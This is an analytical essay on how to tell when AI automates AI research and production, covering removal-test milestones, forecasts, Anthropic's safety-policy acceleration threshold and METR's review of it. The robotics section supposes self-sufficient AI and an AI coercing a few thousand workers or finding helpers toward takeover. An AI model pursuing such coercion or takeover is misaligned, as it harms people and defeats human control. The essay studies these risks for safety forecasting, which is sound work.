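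Bottlenecks make this more plausible. AI that was superhuman at hacking but useless at nursing might add little to output, since nursing would still be a weak link, but it could do enormous damage. Jones makes the same point about misuse, arguing that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because disabling one part of a system can be enough to make the whole system fail. Slow growth is therefore poor evidence that AI isn't yet dangerous.

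Christiano treats world output as a good barometer for other large effects, including military advantage. He expects less powerful AI to raise annual growth to something like 50% before any AI can double output in a year, and probably years before. If so, the rise in GDP growth would serve as a warning. His disagreement with Kokotajlo is mostly about whether the less powerful systems will have time to spread through the economy before much stronger ones replace them. As of 2026, growth is still near 2% while AI capabilities are rising quickly, which seems to fit Kokotajlo's view better, though adoption could still catch up.

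Another suggestion is to measure growth in the leading countries instead of the whole world. In a discussion of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo agreed this would be better, because growth will presumably accelerate there first, but he thought most of his objections still applied.

GDP is also a poor measure of very large improvements in a few products. Suppose households spend half their money on digital services and half on care for children and the elderly. If the price of digital services falls by 99%, the old basket costs 50.5% of what it did. If the price falls by 99.99%, the basket costs 50.005%. Real income, measured by how many of these baskets people can afford, roughly doubles in both cases, even though digital services are a hundred times cheaper in the second. Statisticians update their baskets, but a product gets less weight as people spend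 a smaller share of their income on it.

Investors' expectations could give an earlier signal. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise before growth does. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab considers long-term real interest rates mild evidence because they are high but not decisively outside their historical range. Wachter and Wachter's *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* looks at investment. The five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 are about double that. In the paper's model, spending on this scale makes sense if the firms see a good chance of a boom that multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7.

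Such estimates show what companies are betting on, and companies have overbuilt before, as railway investors did in the 1840s. The spending also counts directly towards GDP. An extra $380 billion is a little over 1% of US output, before subtracting imported chips, so building data centres could noticeably raise measured growth for a year even if the AI they run never automated anything.

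## Thresholds based on what happens if humans are removed

Output can grow for many reasons, including a boom in data-centre construction, so growth figures don't show how much an economy still needs people. A more direct approach is the removal test, a thought experiment about how much a sector would still produce if all its people, or all its machines, disappeared. In April 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed a set of thresholds based on this test.

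### From one cutoff to six milestones

In January, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra had defined full automation of AI research with a single cutoff. AI research counts as fully automated if firing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its technical progress by less than 25%, a number she called "pretty arbitrary". She thought that progress would "basically grind to a halt" if a company tried this at the time, and gave full automation a 10% chance by the end of 2026.

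An arbitrary cutoff is a bigger problem when the event seems close. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) points out that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast. Cotra therefore looked for points on the scale that are meaningful in themselves.

She begins with farming. Tractors and combine harvesters do most of the physical work on a modern farm, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and people would starve as surely as they would have in the year 1000. The loss from removing humans is 100%, and Cotra argues that this has always been true of every major sector. From there she defines three milestones:

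- **Adequacy** is the point at which the loss first drops below 100%, because machines alone can produce something, however slowly.
- **Parity** is the point at which losing the machines first hurts more than losing the humans.
- **Supremacy** is the point at which removing the humans first raises output.

Chess has passed the supremacy threshold. A person who defers to a computer on every move can still draw against another computer, but letting the computer play alone wins the most games per dollar.

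Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for the rest. AI production includes chips, the factories that make them, the suppliers of those factories, and power plants. In the fuller text of the post on Planned Obsolescence, she says she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI research had already reached adequacy, and she expects it to do so within a couple of years. Parity could take another couple of years, which puts it around 2030. Supremacy would follow within a year, because at parity the field would in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands.

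Production comes later in her account. She expects the AI that emerges from this process to learn new skills from far less data, including how to operate robots, run mines and make semiconductors. Passing the three production milestones would then mainly require deploying AI widely enough and building enough machines for it to control. She thinks that by the time AI reaches production supremacy, people would be worse than useless in any physical contest with a measurable outcome, including war.

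### Why the two losses don't add up to 100%

Even if machines contribute 90% of a sector's output, people may contribute more than the other 10%. In Cotra's farming example, yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, and they would fall by 100% without people. These losses add up to more than 190% because people and farm machines are complements, so most of the harvest depends on both and counts towards both losses.

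Let *T* be what people and machines produce together, *M* what the machines would produce alone, and *H* what the people would produce alone. Removing the people costs a share 1 − M/T of output, and removing the machines costs 1 − H/T. The two losses add up to

2 − (M + H)/T,

which is more than 100% whenever people and machines produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. It is exactly 100% only if they don't affect each other, like two teams picking apples in separate orchards.

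Here is how an imaginary sector might pass the milestones. Its workers never get any better at working without machines.

| Together | Machines alone | Humans alone | Effect of removing humans | Effect of removing machines | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 30 | −95% | −70% | Adequate, not at parity |
| 300 | 150 | 30 | −50% | −90% | Past parity |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 30 | +5% | −97% | Supremacy |

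In the second row, the sector is well past parity but fails Cotra's January test, because machines alone would have to produce at least 225 to keep the loss to 25%. In the third row, the people are slowing production, perhaps because machines have to wait for their approval.

Parity does not depend on *T*, because losing the machines reduces output more than losing the people exactly when *M* is greater than *H*. A sector can therefore pass parity while people remain almost indispensable. If the machines in the second row could produce only 31 alone, they would still produce more than the humans' 30, but removing the people would cut output by 90%.

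Cotra describes her 25% cutoff as somewhat beyond parity, but a sector could pass the 25% test before it reaches parity. If people and machines produce 100 together, machines alone produce 80 and people alone produce 90, the sector passes the 25% test but fails parity. This could happen where people and machines are close substitutes, though that seems unlikely in AI research any time soon.

The parity test also needs a rule about what counts as a machine. AI research is impossible without computers, so if removing the machines includes removing computers, *H* is zero and parity arrives at the same time as adequacy. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026) avoids this problem in a related thought experiment, where staff keep their computers but have either no AI assistance or only the AI of 2020.

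### Running the experiment

None of the three milestones needs an arbitrary number like 25%. Adequacy is the simplest to state, because machines only have to produce something without humans. But nobody is likely to check when a sector reaches it. In the first row of the table, a company that tested for adequacy by sending all its workers home would lose 95% of its output. Cotra makes the same point about AI research, where no one would bother to hand the work over to systems that might be barely adequate. A company would recoup the cost of the test only near supremacy, or slightly earlier if it saved more in wages than it lost in output.

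Whether machines alone produce anything can also depend on how long the humans are gone. In April, Cotra thought that if people stopped doing AI research, teams of AI agents would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. But she also wondered whether tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code might advance the field a little over several years. A one-month test probably couldn't distinguish between these outcomes.

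A short test can also make machines look less dependent on humans than they are. If AI agents spend the weekend on experiments that researchers set up on Friday, the researchers' absence barely slows the work until Monday. Similarly, a hydroelectric dam would presumably generate power for some time after its operators left. A useful test would have to exclude this initial period, for example by counting only what the machines produce in the second year after humans are removed.

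The result also depends on whether the organisation is allowed to prepare. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain. Much of the industry's knowledge is tacit, such as which settings stop a particular machine in Taiwan from going wrong, and Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. A large loss therefore doesn't show that the work needs a human, since other people would fail this test as well as machines. The workers may just have left without training a replacement. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because doing so would be profitable, and expects future systems to be better at working out the rest by trial and error.

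The choice of sector boundary may matter most. Cotra's January definition removes the technical staff of one company but leaves its executives, the workers who make its chips and the researchers at rival companies, whose papers its AI can still read. With a wider boundary, the same AI would do worse. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked how anyone could separate the chips and energy that support AI from the rest of the economy, since someone has to mine the ores. Cotra didn't propose a boundary, but said that general-purpose robots would probably do most of this work.

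If the boundary includes everything AI needs, production adequacy becomes what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to maintain itself and keep growing its population if every human died. An AI system could therefore have passed the supremacy threshold within a research department while the whole economy was still below the adequacy threshold.

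### Evidence from partial removals

Nobody will run the full experiment, so forecasters have to rely on weaker evidence, such as how much AI can do unattended. METR rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 could do about half of tasks that take around 12 hours, up from five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will be able to do about half of software tasks that would take an expert years to decades, provided the tasks are cheap and easy to check and don't need many new ideas.

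These results are weaker evidence about removal than they seem, because a person chose each task and usually supplied a way to tell whether the AI had finished it. If humans were removed, AI systems would also have to decide what was worth doing and notice when a whole line of work was failing, which they seem to be worse at. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites AI's continuing struggle to run a business as evidence on timelines. A better trial would leave agents in charge of a real research programme for a month, and then for longer periods if they managed it.

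Strikes are closer to a removal, because many people stop work at once and the employer doesn't choose which ones. But managers and customers usually fill some of the gaps. When a dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, people kept paying each other with cheques that no bank would clear, and shopkeepers and publicans judged whose cheques were good. The country coped because other people took over the banks' work, which the removal test rules out.

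Staff cuts can mislead in a different way, because a company keeps the researchers it needs most. Suppose an AI company fires 50 of its 100 researchers and progress slows by 5%. Doubling that figure gives a slowdown of only 10% for firing all 100, well within Cotra's 25% cutoff. But if the last five researchers choose the experiments that everyone else's work depends on, firing them could stop progress altogether. A series of progressively deeper cuts would be better evidence than a single cut, particularly if the company didn't have to rehire anyone.

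The other half of the parity test is easier to run, because companies can work without AI for a while and then switch it back on. They would still need to be careful about what they measure. Redwood Research distinguishes how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI from how much faster employees would have to work to make up for losing it. The first number can be much larger, because people use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise skip.

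A rough calculation shows how this evidence could help. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer from a METR report that by November AI had made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. Removing the AI would then slow progress by about 41% (1 − 1/1.7). Anthropic would be at parity only if removing its human researchers would slow progress by less than that. If Cotra was right in April that removing the humans would slow progress by close to 100%, AI research was still far from parity in November, unless AI had become much better at working alone since April.

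### Forecasts for AI research

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland and colleagues work, also uses removal tests, but phrases them as choices a company would make. The narrowest is the Automated Coder, which marks parity between AI and humans in a single role. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

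A company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), roughly, if it would rather fire all its human researchers and keep the AI than have the world's best human researchers work without AI. This threshold is harder to meet than Cotra's parity, which requires the AI to beat only the people who already work at the company. The project's third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. This milestone doesn't test what happens if humans are removed, but Lifland and colleagues expect such AI to be able to automate all white-collar work.

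In November they all forecast that SAR would likely arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed AI development substantially. Since SAR is the stricter test, this implies parity in AI research by then too, around three years earlier than Cotra had forecast in April. The project's forecasts had shortened quickly since August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines than before. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected SAR soonest, gave it only a 50% chance then of arriving before 2029.

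Lifland and colleagues reached the new date by several methods. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate, gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's data on how many of its research tasks are automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The project's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because they rely heavily on recent data from one company and the authors say that METR's report influenced them more than any other source.

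Other forecasters have been more cautious, or have had a different milestone in mind.

| Forecast | Milestone | What machines must do without humans | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, April | Parity in AI research | Beat a company's own staff working without AI | Around 2030 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | All of the research | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
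| Clark, May | AI research with no humans involved | Plausibly build their own successor | At least 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | SAR | Beat the world's best researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | TED-AI | Not a removal test | 35–65% before 2028 |

The third row comes from *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a probability about twice Redwood's for the same date. They may disagree less than this suggests, because Clark's definition sets no minimum speed for the AI's work. A system that took five years to build a slightly better successor might count. That would be adequacy, which AI should reach well before it can replace a company's researchers without slowing the company down.

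Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He notes that recursive self-improvement has no single starting moment, but he finds it useful to talk about a point at which it has clearly begun. The removal test could help identify that point if companies were willing to publish what happens when their researchers are away.

### Why AI production may lag

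Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. He gives it less than a 10% chance of happening within twenty years, and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening. Much of the disagreement is about robots.

Lee has found from reporting on robotics that it takes longer than people expect. He once visited a company whose delivery robots, boxes on wheels, already worked well, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was much larger, but the robots still weren't everywhere. Humanoid robots are harder to build because they have to match the fine touch of human hands and the human body's ability to work for decades without factory repairs. Once someone has a prototype that matches people, Lee expects it to take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

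Cotra replies that companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that these robots are useless mostly because of poor software. If so, better AI could make existing designs useful quickly. Suppose factories make 10,000 robots this year and double production every year. They will have built 10 million in ten years, 100 million in a little over thirteen and a billion in nearly seventeen. If AI needs only a few million robots, as Cotra suggests, her date is possible. Even Lee's billion robots wouldn't take fifty years at this rate, so his forecast must depend mostly on the doubling starting late or stopping.

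The evidence so far doesn't settle whether it has started. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that humanoid production is growing faster than production of many products did at a similar stage, but the numbers are still tiny. The robots can't yet do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing. That demand could run out long before production reaches the millions.

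Lee also doubts that companies will try to replace people completely. A cheap specialised robot can often do 95 to 99% of a job if a person carries parts to it and repairs it. A company could expand by building more robots and hiring a few more people. Output would rise enormously, but removing the humans would still reduce it by 100%.

Redwood Research's forecasts fall between these views. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers* summarizes its median forecasts as early 2031 for parity in AI research and late 2034 for parity across AI production and military conflict. Physical work therefore adds almost four years, a much shorter delay than Lee expects.

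Cotra suggests also tracking how many people AI still needs. She guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions. This number could fall far before production became adequate, for instance if AI did all the planning and directed unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. She asks whether a thousand such workers might be enough, while Lee thinks it would take tens of millions because mines, forests and telephone poles are spread all over the world. The number matters for safety because an AI that needed only a few thousand people might be able to coerce them or find willing helpers. An AI takeover could then become possible while the removal test still showed a loss of 100%.

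## Thresholds based on AI speeding up AI research

AI could double or triple the pace of AI research even if all progress would still stop without people. A threshold based on the pace of progress can account for this. The most detailed threshold of this kind that a company has published is in Anthropic's safety policy, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met that threshold.

### Why self-improvement might be a real boundary

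In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) only for AI that designs and develops its own successor without human help. By that definition, it hasn't happened yet. *RSI Is the New AGI* recounts how the term spread quickly on social media after their essay appeared. For many people, it has replaced AGI as the event to watch for.

This threshold is attractive partly because there is a reason to expect things to be different afterwards. If AI does all AI research, every improvement in AI also improves the researchers, which is the loop that Good described. Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. By contrast, AI taking over half of all office work doesn't by itself make the other half easier to automate.

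Suppose AI does all of a company's research on a fixed number of chips. Doubling the efficiency of its software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling requires *d* times as much research as the one before, but twice as many researchers work on it, so it takes *d*/2 times as long.

| *d* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
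|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 months | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

If *d* is 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, because 12/(1 − 0.75) is 48 months. Something the calculation leaves out, such as the time needed to run experiments, would have to prevent this. If *d* is 3, AI still improves itself, but each doubling takes longer than the last. So *d* = 2 is a natural cutoff, unlike 50% of tasks or 10% growth.

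Nobody knows *d*. Estimating it would require observing several doublings, and it could change as researchers use up the easy ideas. The calculation also assumes that AI does all the research. As long as people still do an essential part of it, doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles the amount of research done. Full automation could therefore fail to cause an explosion, and research could speed up greatly before AI does all of it.

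Favaro and Clark think the evidence for now points to the second of these, in which AI does most of the work while people choose directions and judge results. They expect bottlenecks to limit the pace, an effect known in computing as Amdahl's law. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, because engineers can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

They don't expect even full self-improvement to change most people's lives right away, because learning the effects of taking a drug for decades still takes decades. If so, full self-improvement would mark a threshold in the history of AI research before everyone else reaches one.

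### Twice the pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. If those people cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do all their work for $5 billion would count. Allowing a higher cost makes sense for a warning, since the price of running a given level of AI has tended to fall quickly.

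The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall AI capabilities at double the earlier rate. The doubled rate has to beat both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations.
- It is plausible that automating research or engineering is a substantial cause, as opposed to more staff or more computing power, so that continuing the trend would probably bring even greater acceleration.

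Google DeepMind and OpenAI have similar thresholds in the safety frameworks they published in 2025, but with different cutoffs.

| Company | AI replaces researchers | AI speeds up progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All research staff, at up to five times the cost | Twice the earlier rate |
| Google DeepMind | Any team working on AI, at about the same cost | "Substantially" above historical rates |
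| OpenAI, "Critical" level | A superhuman research scientist | One generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

One company could therefore sound the alarm at a speed-up of two while another waited for five. Google's version has no number at all.

Anthropic gives an example of what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year, the computing power used for training grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these make a ninefold "effective scaleup". Two normal years would bring a scaleup of 9 × 9, or 81, so a company progressing at double the rate would achieve an 81-fold scaleup in one year. In general, a company progressing at *k* times the normal rate would achieve a 9^k-fold scaleup in one year.

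Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity, an input to research, need not double the rate of progress. Extending its example shows how large the difference is. If AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress but does not change the growth of computing power, algorithms improve ninefold in a year and computing power grows threefold. Together that is a 27-fold scaleup, or a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81-fold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold in that year, which normally takes three years.

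Tripling researchers' productivity might not triple the pace of algorithmic progress, because experiments also need chips and some ideas don't work however quickly people test them. Suppose the pace rises only with the square root of researchers' productivity. Then researchers would have to become nine times as productive to meet the threshold. The square root is a guess, but the example shows why employees can honestly report enormous gains while their company's models improve only somewhat faster.

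### Whether Anthropic crossed it

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, mostly because of its own tests and other evidence that had appeared since. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR criticised for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". More importantly, METR objected that Anthropic had looked for full automation and neglected the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before then.

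Anthropic's next risk report, in August, did address this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR saw a private version of the report and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

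METR published that verdict on 5 November with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining unreleased models' scores, data on computing power and algorithmic efficiency, internal surveys, and records of AI agents' actions. They also interviewed about 15 employees. In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version.

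The main public result comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In the policy's example, a 1.9-fold speedup would mean a 65-fold scaleup in a year instead of 9-fold, and the confidence interval corresponds to a range of 27-fold to 470-fold.

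The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes unreleased models, so anyone relying only on public models would have missed part of the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these unreleased models, known to METR as Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October.

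The cause of the acceleration is harder to determine than its size. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative to AI as the explanation. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, while stressing how uncertain this estimate is. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, matching the figure Lifland and colleagues inferred. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

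The staff polls are the weakest evidence. In informal polls on the company's Slack, employees said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR gave these answers little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because individual gains don't add up to a faster company. On the square-root assumption, however, a 12-fold gain makes algorithmic progress about 3.5 times as fast and total progress about 2.2 times as fast, which is much closer to 1.9 than the original 12-fold figure.

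People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an experiment in early 2025, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, though they believed it had made them faster. METR thinks developers probably do benefit now, but its attempt to repeat the experiment gave only very weak evidence of how much (METR, 2026). METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

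Ajeya Cotra read METR's report alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her and agrees that progress has sped up about twofold. He was mainly surprised that this surprised others, such as Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

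In a securities filing on 2 November, three days before METR's report, Anthropic wrote that it might meet the threshold imminently, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026). In another amendment on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

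Cotra and Anthropic therefore agree that the company has met the threshold, but the evidence for an observed doubling is borderline. The central estimate of the speed-up is 1.9, and the interval extends well above and below 2. METR also warns that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained rate, and if that rate was 20% above METR's baseline, the speed-up would be only about 1.6.

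However, 1.9 is an average over a year. If the pace rose steadily from its old level over those twelve months, it would have to end at 2.8 times that level to average 1.9. The policy doesn't state how long a doubled rate has to last, so someone could argue from the observed data either that the threshold has not quite been reached or that it was crossed some time ago.

The words "or expect" make this uncertainty matter less. They are also well justified, because Anthropic told investors that its data on the pace of progress arrive late, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened. But they make the crossing depend on a forecast, which outsiders can't easily check, especially as Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the removal by saying that publishing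 the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a road map.

### Choosing where the acceleration starts

Any claim that the rate of progress has doubled depends on when the old trend is assumed to have ended. When Anthropic analysed Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, it estimated that progress had accelerated by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.28, depending on the breakpoint it chose. That range runs from below the policy's cutoff of 2 to more than double it.

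For example, suppose a company's best score on a made-up index starts at 100 and rises by 10 points a year for two years, to 120. It then rises by 6 points in half a year and by 20 in the next half-year, when the company releases an unusually strong model.

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1.5 | 10 | 20.7 | 2.1 times |
| Year 2 | 10 | 26 | 2.6 times |
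| Year 2.5 | 10.4 | 40 | 3.8 times |

With a later breakpoint, the estimate depends more on the last model. If the following half-year brings only 5 more points, the bottom estimate drops from 3.8 to 2.4. Mythos Preview was therefore weak evidence on its own. It may also have been larger than earlier Claude models, and a one-time increase in size could raise the score without speeding up later progress. METR's estimate is more reliable than the one from the spring because it draws on several newer models.

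Epoch AI reduces the room for choice by fitting several kinds of trend to the same data. One is a straight line with at most one bend. A statistical criterion that rewards a closer fit but penalises complexity determines whether and where the line bends. Another lets the trend change at the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. If that version fits best, progress may have sped up because of a new training method rather than because AI was doing the research.

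A combined trend can also speed up when none of its parts does. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and the total sped up because Anthropic's share of it grew. The industry as a whole could cross a threshold in the same way, because the fastest company had come to make up more of it.

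### Google and OpenAI

Anthropic's acceleration would be stronger evidence of a general turning point if other companies had found one too, but in October Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up. According to *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, 2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

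FutureSearch, which makes forecasts with AI, notes that Argon's model card lists both of Google's research thresholds as "not reached". FutureSearch estimated a roughly 30% chance that Google would report crossing one by the end of 2027.

At the end of November, however, Google DeepMind's new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He used the term for AI that helps to build its successors, a far weaker sense than Favaro and Clark's.

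The two statements may both be true. Research tends to get harder as people use up the best ideas, so even a large contribution from AI can do no more than keep progress steady. Suppose progress would have slowed to 60% of its old pace without AI, and AI brought it back to 100%. Research would be 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI, but the capability index would keep rising at its old pace. A steady rise in the index is therefore poor evidence that AI contributes little. This speedup wouldn't count under Anthropic's policy, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as in the best earlier period. That seems right for a threshold about danger, since the world has to cope with the actual pace of progress.

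The writer Ramez Naam makes a more thorough sceptical case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which compares forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google have released about how their staff use AI. Many forecasters extrapolate METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete. Naam finds that on real work inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations or the AI 2027 scenario predicted. He attributes the gap to the benchmarks, which leave out messier work because a computer must be able to mark each task as right or wrong.

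Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has released less of this kind, so he hasn't ruled out that Anthropic's progress doubled. His argument is still relevant to Anthropic. METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, and METR warns that Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks that are easy to check. A company's AI could improve twice as fast on such tasks without improving any faster at choosing research projects. If those choices are the bottleneck, the acceleration will fade.

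### Counting code, tasks and good decisions

Outsiders who can't see a company's index have to infer the pace of its research from what it publishes. Favaro and Clark report that the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. They say this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this increase implies, though he notes that some of his colleagues disagree with his result.

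A simple version of the argument treats research as a combination of coding and everything else, such as choosing experiments and reading results. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on each. Let *c* be the amount of code they produce and *n* the amount of other work, both compared with before AI, and let *s* be the elasticity of substitution between them. Research output is then

Y = (½c^((s − 1)/s) + ½n^((s − 1)/s))^(s/(s − 1)).

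If *s* is 1, this becomes the square root of *c* × *n*, and researchers do best to keep splitting their time evenly. Other work stays at its old level, so *n* is 1, and eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the research. If *s* is lower, code is less able to make up for missing judgement, and researchers do best to move some time from coding to other work.

| Elasticity | Research output if code rises 8-fold | If code rises 45-fold |
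|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.5 | 2.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 2.8 times | 6.7 times |

With eight times the code, the answer is above 2 in every row and hardly depends on the elasticity. METR (2026) gives a range of 2.33 to 2.66 for a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. These estimates assume that researchers produce only as much code as is worth their time. One reader objected that if other work were a strict bottleneck, useful code could at most double, because researchers who had spent half their time on other work could at most double that work, so an eightfold increase would be mostly waste. Kwa accepts that some of the code may be padding, much of it may be low-value work nobody would have done before, and researchers may write some of it because coding with AI is fun.

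The 45-fold column corresponds to a figure in Anthropic's November filing, which states that average code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. This average may not be directly comparable with the earlier figure for a typical engineer, since a few people running many agents can raise it greatly. Either way, code volume is no longer informative, because the table now allows any value from 2.5 to almost 7.

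Surveys face a similar problem with low-value work. METR (2026) therefore asked people separately how much faster AI made their tasks and how much more valuable it made their work. Outside estimates of the speed-up tend to be lower than those from staff. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was four times. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the exact question, how long people had spent answering it, and what its leaders believed the true figure was.

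In September Anthropic introduced a different measure, the R&D Automation Index. The index uses a scale that Epoch AI developed, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The scale runs from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

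Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels. By August, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

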